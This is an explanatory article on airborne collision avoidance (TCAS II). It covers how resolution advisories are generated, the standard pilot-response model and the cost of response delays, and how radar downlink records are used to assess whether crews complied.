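# How often and how quickly pilots follow TCAS resolution advisories

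## What TCAS tells a crew to do

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board airliners and larger business jets. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio, warns the pilots when one of them is on course to pass dangerously close and, if the danger persists, tells them to climb, descend or level off. This instruction is called a resolution advisory, or RA. Some newer autopilots can fly the manoeuvre, but ordinarily a pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly it by hand. The protection TCAS gives therefore depends on whether, how soon and in which direction the pilot responds. Aircraft also transmit their advisories to radar stations on the ground, and analysts in Europe and the United States have used those reports to compare what crews did with the instructions they received.

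Work on such a device began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in the mid-1950s. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how two later collisions in California, near San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require it on large airliners. The first commercial units flew in 1990. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, required it worldwide from 2003 and extended the requirement to smaller aircraft in 2005. ICAO calls it ACAS II, and the American name is TCAS II. TCAS I is a simpler device that points out traffic but issues no resolution advisories. "TCAS" on its own here always means TCAS II. In Europe, turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or approved for more than 19 passengers must carry either the current software, version 7.1,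 or ACAS Xa, a newer system that gives pilots almost the same advisories (European Commission, 2025).

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. TCAS is a last resort for when that separation has failed or appears to be failing.

### From interrogation to advisory

TCAS transmits an interrogation on 1030 MHz about once a second. Nearby aircraft reply on 1090 MHz using their transponders, the radios that also answer ground radar. TCAS calculates distance from the time between interrogation and reply, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. The reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude. Modern Mode S transponders each have a unique 24-bit address, so TCAS can interrogate them one at a time, whereas older transponders all reply together. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder,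 and an aircraft that does not report its altitude cannot cause a resolution advisory.

TCAS uses successive replies to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. Engineers call this time tau (τ). In its simplest form, it is the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. Two airliners flying head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so tau is 35 seconds when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart.

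The amount of warning grows with altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), lists the threshold for a resolution advisory as 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet over the ground, 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. When two aircraft drift together slowly on nearly parallel tracks, the estimated time to closest approach (tau) can stay long while the gap becomes very small. TCAS therefore also has fixed distance thresholds, from 0.2 nautical miles at the lowest altitudes to 1.1 at the highest, combined with limits on the difference in altitude. It issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground.

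TCAS usually gives a milder warning, the traffic advisory, before a resolution advisory. It is spoken as "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted closest point, and the other aircraft's symbol on the cockpit display turns amber. It is meant to get the pilots to look out of the window and prepare to act. They must not manoeuvre in response to it, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) reminds them that they must still follow the controller's instructions at this stage. Most traffic advisories are not followed by a resolution advisory. If the two aircraft continue to converge, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, with a red symbol, a spoken command and coloured bands on the vertical speed indicator. Red marks the vertical speeds to avoid, and green marks the one to fly if the advisory calls for a particular speed. Some cockpits show the forbidden pitch angles instead. If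 the other aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, a resolution advisory can come without a traffic advisory before it.

TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. It has no information about either aircraft's clearance from the controller or the altitude set in its autopilot. If a jet is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, the projection carries it on into the traffic above, even though it may be about to level off as cleared. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, reports that most resolution advisories occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still had their required separation when the advisory came. Pilots and controllers often call these "nuisance" advisories, but the crew cannot tell at the time which ones they are,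 because only later analysis of the data can show that.

### Why the advice is always vertical

TCAS never tells a crew to turn, because its antenna cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough to choose between left and right. The bearing error is typically no more than 5 degrees, but EUROCONTROL warns that it can exceed 30. The altitude data is much better because Mode S aircraft report altitude in steps of 25 feet.

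TCAS chooses an advisory in two stages. In the first, as Kuchar and Drumm describe it, TCAS projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after a short fixed delay and that the other aircraft holds its course. It picks whichever leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. This direction, upward or downward, is the *sense* of the advisory. In the second stage, TCAS sets the *strength* by choosing the smallest change of vertical speed that still achieves a required minimum separation, which is 400 feet in Kuchar and Drumm's example. This is meant to disturb the flight as little as possible. TCAS also avoids, where it can, advisories that would take the aircraft through the other's altitude. When it has to issue one, it normally adds the word "crossing" to the announcement. EUROCONTROL notes that pilots find these advisories less intuitive because they seem to point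 the aircraft at the traffic.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange short messages over the Mode S link so that their advisories don't send both aircraft in the same vertical direction. Usually one unit classifies the other aircraft as a threat a moment earlier. If it selects an upward sense, it transmits a restriction against passing above. The second unit must then select a downward sense, though each unit sets the strength of its own advisory. Occasionally both units select the same sense at the same instant. The aircraft with the numerically higher Mode S address then reverses its advisory.

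In what pilots call coordination, one TCAS unit sends the other a message that constrains it, without negotiation. This also constrains both crews, because a crew that flies against its advisory moves in the direction that TCAS has just assigned to the other aircraft. In most encounters between two equipped aircraft, however, only one receives a resolution advisory.

### The advisories

TCAS uses a small set of advisories. The vertical speeds below are for version 7.1. An *initial* advisory is the first in an encounter, and a *subsequent* one is any later change to it.

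| Advisory | Spoken announcement | Vertical speed to fly | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | "Climb, climb" | 1,500 ft/min upward | Initial, or strengthened from a weaker upward advisory |
| Descend | "Descend, descend" | 1,500 ft/min downward | Initial, or strengthened from a weaker downward advisory |
| Level Off | "Level off, level off" | 0 ft/min | Initial, or weakened from a stronger advisory |
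| Monitor Vertical Speed | "Monitor vertical speed" | No change, but stay out of the red band | Usually initial |
| Maintain Vertical Speed | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | The present rate, already 1,500 ft/min or more | Initial, strengthened or reversed |
| Increase Climb, Increase Descent | "Increase climb" or "Increase descent", each repeated | 2,500 ft/min in the same direction | Strengthened only |
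| Reversed Climb, reversed Descend | "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW" | 1,500 ft/min in the new direction | Reversed only |

Monitor Vertical Speed is a *preventive* advisory, which requires no manoeuvre. It prohibits a range of vertical speeds, which may be any climb, any descent, or a climb or descent faster than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. A crew that does nothing has complied, provided that the aircraft stays outside that range. *Corrective* advisories, such as Climb and Level Off, require a change in vertical speed.

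A Level Off advisory has a sense, upward or downward, even though its target vertical speed is zero. It is a downward advisory for a climbing aircraft, because it reduces upward speed, and an upward advisory for a descending one. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) warns that the crew must level off promptly rather than continue to the next standard flight level. Version 7.1 introduced the "Level Off" announcement to replace "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some crews had misunderstood.

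TCAS reassesses the advisory every second. If the projected separation is too small, it strengthens the advisory, for instance from Level Off to Climb or from Climb to Increase Climb. This can happen because the other aircraft manoeuvres or because the crew responds late or too weakly. If the response has already produced enough separation, TCAS weakens the advisory, typically from Climb or Descend to Level Off, so that the aircraft strays no further than necessary from its assigned altitude. If the original direction is no longer working, TCAS reverses it, for instance from Climb to Descend.

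A reversal is especially awkward when an aircraft is descending at more than 2,500 feet per minute and its crew has not yet responded to a Climb advisory. TCAS may reverse the advisory and announce "Maintain vertical speed, maintain", without the urgent "NOW" that marks other reversals. A pilot who has just begun to pull up then has to return to the descent, and the aircraft's vertical speed may already be in the red by the time the pilot looks at the display.

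When the danger has passed, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict". The advisory can also disappear without that announcement, for example when the aircraft descends below 1,000 feet or TCAS loses track of the other aircraft. In those cases, the other aircraft may still be a danger.

### What the crew must do

The basic procedure is much the same everywhere. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, a summary for airlines based on ICAO's provisions, calls for the crew to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory smoothly. They should respond within 5 seconds to an initial corrective advisory and within 2.5 seconds to a strengthened or reversed one. The pilot brings the vertical speed into the green band and holds it there.

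The required change of pitch is small. European guidance gives a rule of thumb that the change in degrees needed to reach 1,500 feet per minute from level flight is 1,000 divided by the true airspeed in knots, which is 4 degrees at 250 knots and 2 degrees at 500. Exceeding the commanded vertical speed may create a conflict with a third aircraft or injure people in the cabin.

A resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. If TCAS announces a climb while the controller is instructing the aircraft to descend, the crew climbs and answers "Unable, TCAS RA". This is partly because a controller generally does not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it, and may issue an instruction that contradicts it. The FAA notes that midair collisions have happened when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Advisories also take precedence over right-of-way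 rules, but not over stall, wind shear or ground-proximity warnings.

If an advisory takes a crew away from its clearance, the crew must tell the controller "TCAS RA" as soon as workload allows. It does not add "climb" or "descend", because the advisory's direction may change. Under the ICAO procedure, the controller answers "Roger", does not try to change the aircraft's path or heading, and is no longer responsible for separating it from the other traffic in the encounter. American controllers may continue to issue instructions that do not contradict the advisory. After TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", the crew returns to its last clearance or accepts a new one, and reports that to the controller.

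### When the crew can see the other aircraft

ICAO and the FAA differ on what a crew may do when it has the traffic in sight and judges that it will miss. ICAO's operating procedures, as EUROCONTROL reports them, allow a crew not to follow a resolution advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. This rule applies in every class of airspace, in clear weather as well as cloud, and even when the crew can see the traffic.

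Annex 2 of ICAO's standards, which contains the international rules of the air, leaves the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert a collision", and expressly includes manoeuvres based on resolution advisories among those actions. The natural effect of this provision is to stop a pilot from using another rule as an excuse for inaction, and it is hard to read as permission to disregard TCAS.

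The FAA's 2024 advisory circular, which is not a regulation, says the pilot should respond immediately unless that would jeopardise the flight or the crew "can ensure separation with definitive visual acquisition of the aircraft causing the RA". The visual exception applies only if there is no doubt that the aircraft in sight caused the advisory, that aircraft is not a collision hazard, and nothing else complicates the situation. The guidance it replaced, the FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013), had the same exception but did not list the collision-hazard condition. The American text is therefore somewhat closer to ICAO's than it was, but still differs from it.

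Declining an advisory is easiest to defend on visual approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where a crew may be watching the other aircraft throughout the descent and the FAA accepts that unwanted advisories are likely. Even there, the FAA says crews should normally comply, and its cautions are good reasons not to rely on sight. The aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory, or it may be about to manoeuvre on a coordinated advisory of its own. Altitude differences are also hard to judge by eye, particularly at cruising height with a hazy horizon. The FAA adds that a crew that declines an advisory takes responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

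Neither the American nor the ICAO rule permits a crew to manoeuvre against an advisory, even when it has the traffic in sight. The American exception allows a crew that sees the other aircraft to continue on its path without following the advisory. Over Europe, doing so departs from the ICAO rule. Permitted conduct and a departure from the rule look identical on radar, which records where an aircraft went but not what its pilots could see.

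## The response the collision-avoidance logic assumes

To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS must predict how the aircraft will move after the advisory sounds, which depends on how the pilot responds. Its logic therefore contains a simple description of that response, known as the standard pilot model. In this model, the pilot does nothing for a fixed delay, then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a constant acceleration until it reaches the commanded speed, and then holds that speed.

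The model uses g, the acceleration due to gravity (about 32 feet per second every second), as its unit of acceleration. At 0.25 g, the vertical speed changes by roughly 480 feet per minute each second. People on board feel a quarter heavier than usual in a pull-up and a quarter lighter when the nose goes down.

| Advisory | Delay | Acceleration | Vertical speed to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Climb or Descend | 5 s | 0.25 g | 1,500 ft/min |
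| Initial Level Off | 5 s | 0.25 g | 0 ft/min |
| Later change to Climb, Descend or Level Off, same sense | 2.5 s | 0.25 g | 1,500 or 0 ft/min |
| Increase Climb or Increase Descent | 2.5 s | 0.35 g | 2,500 ft/min |
| Reversed Climb or Descend | 2.5 s | 0.35 g | 1,500 ft/min in the new direction |

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership behind Europe's air traffic research programme, lists these values in its requirements for autopilots that fly advisories themselves. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 gives a shorter version, with 5 seconds and 0.25 g for the initial advisory and 2.5 seconds and 0.35 g for subsequent ones. Read literally, the booklet applies 0.35 g to every later advisory, whereas SESAR applies it only to reversals and the two "Increase" advisories. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, an article on software for checking crews' responses, makes the same distinction as SESAR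 and calls the advisories that need 0.35 g "exigent".

TCAS assumes that the pilot will start responding to every initial advisory after exactly 5 seconds, because it cannot predict whether a particular pilot will be quick or slow. For the crew, 5 seconds is a limit, and starting sooner is better.

Londner and Moss (2017) note in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the parameters of ICAO's Standard Pilot Model conform to what the TCAS logic assumes. The model is therefore not independent evidence of how pilots behave. Researchers also simulate encounters using models in which pilots respond after varying delays or sometimes fail to respond.

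### Projecting the manoeuvre

To choose the sense of an advisory, TCAS applies this model twice, once for a climb and once for a descent. In each projection, the aircraft continues on its current path for 5 seconds, then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation.

The FAA explains that TCAS selects the direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if that direction gives at least the required separation, even when crossing would give more.

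Suppose an aircraft is flying level and another is 280 feet below it, climbing at 720 feet per minute, with 25 seconds to the closest point. In that time the second aircraft will rise 300 feet, to 20 feet above the first one's present altitude. The modelled pilot can move the first aircraft about 460 feet up or down, so descending would leave 480 feet between them and climbing would leave 440. If the required separation is 400 feet, as in Kuchar and Drumm's example, TCAS chooses the climb because it provides enough separation without the aircraft crossing altitudes.

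The second stage sets the advisory's strength, using projections with the same delay and acceleration but different target speeds. Kuchar and Drumm give the example of an aircraft already descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the advisory comes. TCAS tests five targets, from a mild limit on the descent to a full climb, and selects the smallest change that gives 400 feet of vertical separation, which is to slow the descent to 500 feet per minute. If the other aircraft had been 100 feet higher, TCAS would have advised the pilot to stop descending, and if it had been 200 feet higher, to climb.

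This preference for the gentlest sufficient manoeuvre leaves little margin for a late response. In the example of the level aircraft, the climb was expected to produce 440 feet, but a pilot who starts 2 seconds late gets 390. The advisory is still in the right direction, but it no longer achieves the separation TCAS selected it to provide. The FAA therefore says that separation will be adequate only if the pilot responds as the logic expects.

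Version 7.1 replaces every corrective limit of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute with Level Off. This adds some margin in one common situation, because Level Off is stronger than the calculation requires. Kuchar and Drumm's descending aircraft would now receive Level Off.

An earlier revision, version 7.0, adapted the logic to the way pilots behave. When one equipped aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending, and they are still well apart in altitude, TCAS first tells both crews to limit their vertical speeds. The crews probably intend to do this anyway, to level off at adjacent flight levels. TCAS strengthens the advisory only if it detects no response or if one aircraft accelerates towards the other. The FAA explains that pilots had not followed most of the initial advisories that reversed their vertical movement, and that controllers found the ones pilots did follow disruptive.

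The projection also assumes that the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre. Some aircraft cannot climb at the required rate at high altitude, or with certain flap and landing gear settings. Their TCAS installations can disable Climb and Increase Climb advisories in those conditions, which removes those manoeuvres from the comparison.

### What a second of delay costs

The effect of a late response can be calculated with elementary mechanics. For example, a level aircraft might receive a Climb advisory 25 seconds before the closest point, the threshold for altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. The advisory commands a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The aircraft stays level for 5 seconds, then accelerates upward at 0.25 g, or about 8 feet per second squared. It reaches the commanded rate 3.1 seconds later, after gaining 39 feet. In the remaining 16.9 seconds it gains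 another 422 feet, for a total of about 460.

If the pilot waits one more second, the whole manoeuvre happens a second later, and the aircraft loses one second of climbing at the full rate, or 25 feet of height.

The same calculation works for any change of vertical speed. If T is the time to the closest point, d the pilot's delay, a the acceleration and Δv the size of the change in vertical speed, then the manoeuvre displaces the aircraft from its original path by

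Δv × (T − d) − Δv² ÷ 2a

provided that it reaches the new speed before the closest point. The first term is what an instantaneous change of speed would achieve after the delay. The second is the distance lost because the change is gradual. Each extra second of delay costs Δv, so the bigger the required change of speed, the more expensive it is to hesitate.

For example, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute must change its vertical speed by 3,500 feet per minute, or 58 feet per second, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. This takes about 7.3 seconds at 0.25 g. The aircraft loses 167 feet during the initial delay and another 69 feet as it pulls up, reaching its lowest point about 9 seconds after the advisory. It reaches the commanded climb rate at 12.3 seconds. At the closest point, 25 seconds after the advisory, it is only about 120 feet higher than when the advisory sounded.

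Without the manoeuvre, the aircraft would have been 833 feet below its altitude at the time of the advisory, so the response has moved it more than 950 feet from its projected path. Each additional second of delay now reduces that difference by 58 feet. If the pilot starts after 7 seconds instead of 5, the aircraft ends up almost exactly at the altitude where the advisory came.

For a Level Off advisory, the relevant measure is how far the aircraft climbs or descends before levelling off. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute rises another 236 feet if the pilot responds as modelled, and 403 feet if the pilot responds after 10 seconds. The longer climb takes up a large part of the normal 1,000-foot separation between an aircraft levelling off and the traffic above it.

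A late response is also more serious near the ground, where TCAS gives less warning. The table applies the formula to a level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, using the resolution advisory thresholds for low, middle and high altitudes.

| Time to closest point | Gain with 5 s delay | Gain with 10 s delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 210 ft | 85 ft | 59% |
| 25 s | 460 ft | 335 ft | 27% |
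| 35 s | 710 ft | 585 ft | 18% |

The loss is 125 feet in every case. Near the ground, that is more than half of what the manoeuvre would have achieved, although TCAS also requires less vertical separation at low altitude.

A firmer pull can make up for some delay, but not much. At 0.15 g instead of 0.25 g, the level aircraft moves 26 feet less vertically, about the same loss as from waiting another second. SESAR found a similar trade-off when it simulated autopilots with delays of 3, 4, 5 and 7 seconds and several accelerations, and compared them with pilots who responded manually in the standard way. With a 3-second delay, as little as 0.15 g lowered the collision rate in every scenario. A 4-second delay required 0.20 g, and a 5-second delay required 0.30 g. The last figure is higher than the standard 0.25 g partly because SESAR gave each autopilot a single delay and acceleration for all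 advisories, including reversals, to which the modelled pilot responds faster and harder.

### Why later advisories allow less time

By the time TCAS strengthens or reverses an advisory, the aircraft are closer together. A reversal also requires a large change in vertical speed. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute that must now descend at the same rate has to change its vertical speed by 50 feet per second. Each second of delay therefore leaves it another 50 feet above where it should be, because it rises 25 feet when it should have descended 25.

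Suppose that the level aircraft from the first calculation responds to Climb exactly as modelled, and that TCAS reverses the advisory 10 seconds after issuing it, with 15 seconds left until the closest point. The aircraft has climbed 86 feet by then, and it climbs another 62 feet during the 2.5-second response delay. It then takes 4.4 seconds at 0.35 g to change from the full climb to the full descent. At the closest point, it is 139 feet below its altitude when the advisory reversed.

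If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond to the reversal, the descent shrinks to 14 feet. With both the 5-second delay and the gentler 0.25 g that were good enough for the first advisory, the aircraft is still 30 feet above its altitude at the reversal when the two aircraft are closest. The shorter delay and harder acceleration make it possible for a reversal to work so late.

Kuchar and Drumm note that TCAS updates its information once a second and smooths its estimates, so the estimates lag when an aircraft suddenly changes its vertical speed. The crew and the aircraft add their own delays. Together, these delays can produce what they call an out-of-phase response, in which the aircraft is still carrying out one instruction when TCAS has already issued the opposite one, and separation shrinks further.

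A strengthened advisory in the same direction is less demanding to follow. An aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 1.5 seconds at 0.35 g to reach the 2,500 feet per minute that Increase Climb requires, and it gets there 4 seconds after the announcement. Each further second of delay leaves the aircraft 17 feet lower than the logic assumes, or 42 feet lower if the crew has not yet responded to the original Climb and the aircraft is still level.

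### Where the 5 and 2.5 seconds came from

There is no known empirical basis for either figure. The 1980s trials either assumed the 5-second figure and tested pilots against it, or measured something else.

The most direct test was a NASA and FAA simulator experiment, reported by Chappell, Billings and colleagues (1989) in *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)*. Sixteen three-person airline crews each flew eight flights in a Boeing 727 simulator during a simulated working day, twelve crews with TCAS and four without. One question was whether pilots could begin a manoeuvre "within the 5 sec allocated by the TCAS logic".

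Over 57 advisories that required a manoeuvre, the pilots first moved the control column or throttle after an average of 1.9 seconds (standard deviation 1.3), well within the 5 seconds that the standard model assumes. Only one pilot exceeded 5 seconds, taking 7. All of them moved the controls in the right direction. In climbs they reached 1,500 feet per minute an average of 4.7 seconds after the advisory, compared with the 8.1 seconds that the standard model implies from level flight. Descents took 6.2 seconds. The pilots estimated their own reaction times at nearly twice the measured values.

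These times are probably faster than airline crews would achieve in ordinary service. Chappell and colleagues make the same point, noting that the pilots knew TCAS was being studied. The pilots had also been trained on it the day before and received about one resolution advisory per flight hour, while crews on airline flights with early TCAS equipment had received one in about 22 hours. Individual times are approximate because the computer recorded the controls only once a second. The pilots also changed altitude more than they needed to. When they left level flight to follow an advisory, they moved an average of 852 feet when 652 would have been enough, partly because the simulator's instruments could only command 2,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500.

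Earlier work in real aircraft provides much less information about delay. When Piedmont Airlines first carried a prototype on scheduled flights in 1982, its pilots could not see the TCAS displays, so there were no response times to measure. The FAA followed with flight tests in 1983 and 1984, using a Boeing 727 based at its Technical Center in Atlantic City. Rehmann (1986) describes these tests in *Comprehensive Test and Evaluation of the Dalmo Victor TCAS II Industry Prototype*. Thirteen pilots from airlines and the FAA took a day of ground training, then flew staged encounters with one or two other aircraft and approaches to busy airports. The pilots did not know that the staged encounters had built-in safety margins of a quarter of a nautical mile and 300 feet.

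Rehmann's graph of the pilots' responses shows how far they departed from their flight path and their greatest vertical speed, but not how long they took to start responding. The pilots also judged 82% of the advisories timely, but that is their opinion of when TCAS issued the advisories rather than a measure of their own response time.

In the flight tests, Rehmann counted 10 cases of no response to an advisory to climb or descend, and 9 of no response to an advisory that limited vertical speed. Some pilots saw that the other aircraft would pass safely and did not manoeuvre. Others tried to manoeuvre the wrong way. Spoken advisories then included phrases such as "don't descend", and pilots who listened without looking at the instrument missed the "don't". The designers changed the phrase to "limit vertical rate". The standard pilot model includes neither failure, because its pilot always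 responds in the right direction.

A Boeing simulator study measured response times before these flights took place. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System Developmental Simulation*, Boucek, White and colleagues (1982) presented 13 experienced pilots with 225 alerts each to compare cockpit displays and choose one for later trials. They measured response time up to the point when the pilot had performed the correct response, while in the NASA study Chappell and colleagues measured it up to the first movement of the controls. The two measures are not interchangeable, and neither exactly matches the delay in the standard model, which ends when the aircraft begins to accelerate.

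The 5 seconds most likely began as a design allowance. In 1974 the FAA had given the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, the task of developing the collision-avoidance algorithms, and an algorithm that projects a manoeuvre needs a value for the pilot's delay. If the value were too short, ordinary pilots could not carry out the advisories in time. If it were too long, TCAS would have to warn earlier, when it was less clear whether the aircraft would come close, and would give more false alarms. Chappell and colleagues describe the system as a balance of this kind. Their results suggest that 5 seconds was a comfortable allowance for alert pilots who were expecting something to happen.

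Even less evidence supports the 2.5-second delay assumed for a changed advisory. It is reasonable to expect a faster reaction, since by then the pilot should have disconnected the autopilot and be flying by hand. But reaction times in the NASA experiment averaged 1.9 seconds and varied widely, so many pilots would take longer than 2.5 seconds if they were no quicker the second time. *Pilot performance research for TCAS* (Chappell, 1990) summarises a later simulator study of amended advisories and reports that pilots responded quickly and accurately. This is the closest the early research comes to testing the shorter delay, and it followed the 1989 publication of the standard for the first TCAS II units in regular airline service.

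## How radar records are turned into a verdict on the crew

In the simulator studies, researchers timed pilots' responses by their control movements. For ordinary flights, most of the published evidence comes from radar, which gives an aircraft's position and altitude every few seconds, along with a short message reporting that an advisory is active. An analyst has to work out from these records when the advisory began and how the aircraft's vertical speed changed afterwards, then apply a rule to decide whether the crew followed it. Researchers have used three rules, which can lead to different verdicts on the same manoeuvre.

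### The RA downlink

Engineers call the message that reports an active advisory the RA downlink. The aircraft's transponder sends it only in reply to an interrogation from a Mode S radar, as Olszta and Olson explain in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (2011). A rotating radar interrogates an aircraft once per turn, when its antenna points that way, so the radars that serve American airports receive the report about every 4.6 seconds.

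The message uses yes-or-no flags to show whether the advisory is corrective or preventive, whether its sense is upward or downward, and whether it involves an increase, a reversal or an altitude crossing. It also contains details of the other aircraft, and the transponder reports when the advisory has ended. The sense flag matters most for Level Off, which sounds the same in the cockpit whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. EUROCONTROL's main study of the subject, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), uses this flag to score upward and downward Level Off advisories separately.

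The flags in the downlink do not include vertical speed limits, so an analyst cannot tell whether a crew complied with a Monitor Vertical Speed advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore left all 144 of these advisories in their sample unscored. The downlink also omits the required rate for Maintain Vertical Speed advisories, so the researchers assumed that it equalled the aircraft's vertical speed when the message arrived. Only three of their first advisories were of this type, so the assumption has little effect on their results.

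Older American equipment reports even less. About 37% of the recordings available to Londner and Moss use the TCAS version 6.04a format, which does not distinguish between the advisories to adjust vertical speed or level off.

The most serious omission from the radar records is the time at which an advisory began. Suppose an airliner is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and its TCAS announces a Climb advisory one second after the radar antenna has swept past. Nobody on the ground receives any sign of this until the next sweep, 3.6 seconds later, by which time the aircraft has descended another 120 feet. The reply to that sweep reports the Climb advisory but not when it began, so the analyst knows only that it began after the previous sweep.

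Software then matches the message with the radar tracks of the two aircraft, which supply their positions and altitudes. In the American programme, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the FAA, does this matching. It interpolates each track to one point per second, which makes calculation easier, and stores the result permanently. The points between radar sweeps are therefore estimates.

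The laboratory also deletes the aircraft's Mode S address and the day of the month to protect the privacy of pilots, controllers and aircraft operators. Researchers who use the database therefore cannot trace a crew and ask why it acted as it did. Londner and Moss note in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018) that the recordings also contain nothing about traffic advisories or conversations with the controller.

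### The American network and the European recordings

The FAA started its monitoring programme, the TCAS Operational Performance Assessment (TOPA), in 2008, with plans for 21 sites in 18 areas around busy airports. *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) is an early analysis of more than 15,000 advisories that radars in five of these areas recorded between April and September 2009.

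Londner and Moss call the radar network the TCAS RA Monitoring System, or TRAMS. In 2017 they reported 21 radars and more than 550,000 recorded encounters, and a year later 22 radars and more than 700,000 encounters. Twenty of the 21 are airport radars with a range of 60 nautical miles. The other, at Parker in Colorado, has a range of 200 nautical miles, but Londner and Moss considered it too slow to use because it takes about 10 seconds to rotate. Their results therefore mostly describe flying near large airports.

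TRAMS can record one encounter more than once. If both aircraft receive advisories, it stores a separate record for each, and two radars with overlapping coverage may record the same advisory. Londner and Moss removed the duplicates from overlapping coverage, along with military and formation flights and encounters in which TCAS reversed its advisory. They kept only encounters whose first advisory was Climb or Descend, which make up about 31% of the recordings. This left 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016.

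The European sample is far smaller but includes much more high-altitude flying. Michalski and Drozdowski used 12 months of radar data from the dense airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Two aircraft came near each other more than a million times, and in 1,084 of these encounters at least one aircraft received a resolution advisory. These encounters produced 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,000 flight hours. They discarded corrupted or inconsistent messages and advisories too short to assess, which left 1,176. They assumed that every aircraft had TCAS version 7.1, as European rules required.

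About 65% of these 1,176 advisories were Level Off, and 23% were Climb or Descend. Londner and Moss did not score Level Off. A European compliance rate for all advisories and an American one for Climb and Descend therefore measure responses to mostly different instructions.

### Limits on timing

Radar measures vertical speed poorly over short periods. Aircraft report their altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, depending on their equipment. A single 25-foot step between two sweeps 4.6 seconds apart looks like a vertical speed of 326 feet per minute, and a 100-foot step looks like 1,304, which is most of the vertical speed a Climb advisory requires.

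Reporting altitude in steps also delays the first sign of a response. With 25-foot steps, a level aircraft that begins to climb at 0.25 g may take 2.5 seconds to rise far enough to guarantee a change in its reported altitude. With 100-foot steps, it may take 5.5 seconds. The new altitude then reaches the ground only when the radar next sweeps past the aircraft.

Analysts smooth out the steps in the altitude reports. Londner and Moss passed the reports through a simulation tool that models how aircraft can move. The European recordings come from the tracking software that feeds controllers' screens. This software updates every 4 seconds and uses assumptions about each aircraft's position to give the controller a good display. If an aircraft suddenly pulls up, the software's estimate of its vertical speed lags at first. Michalski and Drozdowski filtered the data further to reduce this lag.

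Tracker lag makes a crew's response look slower than it was. The missing timestamp can make it look faster, because if the analyst starts counting when the first downlink arrives, a reading taken "8 seconds after the advisory" in the European data may really show the aircraft up to 12 seconds after it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out in any particular case.

The missing timestamp also affects the estimate of the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began. At 0.25 g, vertical speed changes by about 2,400 feet per minute in 5 seconds, so a quick crew could have completed most of its manoeuvre before the first downlink. Londner and Moss therefore took each aircraft's starting vertical speed from 5 seconds before that downlink, when the crew could not yet have responded to the advisory.

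These limits make it impossible to tell whether a particular crew met the 2.5-second allowance for a changed advisory. Suppose an antenna sweeps past an aircraft at 0 seconds and again at 4.6 seconds. In one encounter, TCAS reverses a Climb advisory to Descend at 0.1 seconds and the crew starts to respond at 5.1 seconds, a delay of 5 seconds. In another, TCAS reverses the advisory between the same two sweeps, but at 2.6 seconds. The crew again starts to respond at 5.1 seconds, a delay of exactly the 2.5 seconds that the standard model assumes.

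Both aircraft fly the same path and first report the reversal at 4.6 seconds, so their radar records are identical, even though one crew took twice as long as the other to respond. More precise altitude reports would not show which crew was slower, because the crews differ only in when they heard the announcement.

An average delay is easier to estimate than an individual one. Advisories should begin at random points in the antenna's rotation, so the first downlink arrives about 2.3 seconds late on average, and an analyst with thousands of cases could subtract that. Altitude steps and smoothing would still blur the start of the manoeuvre. Londner and Moss judged the TRAMS data too coarse for this and measured neither delay nor acceleration.

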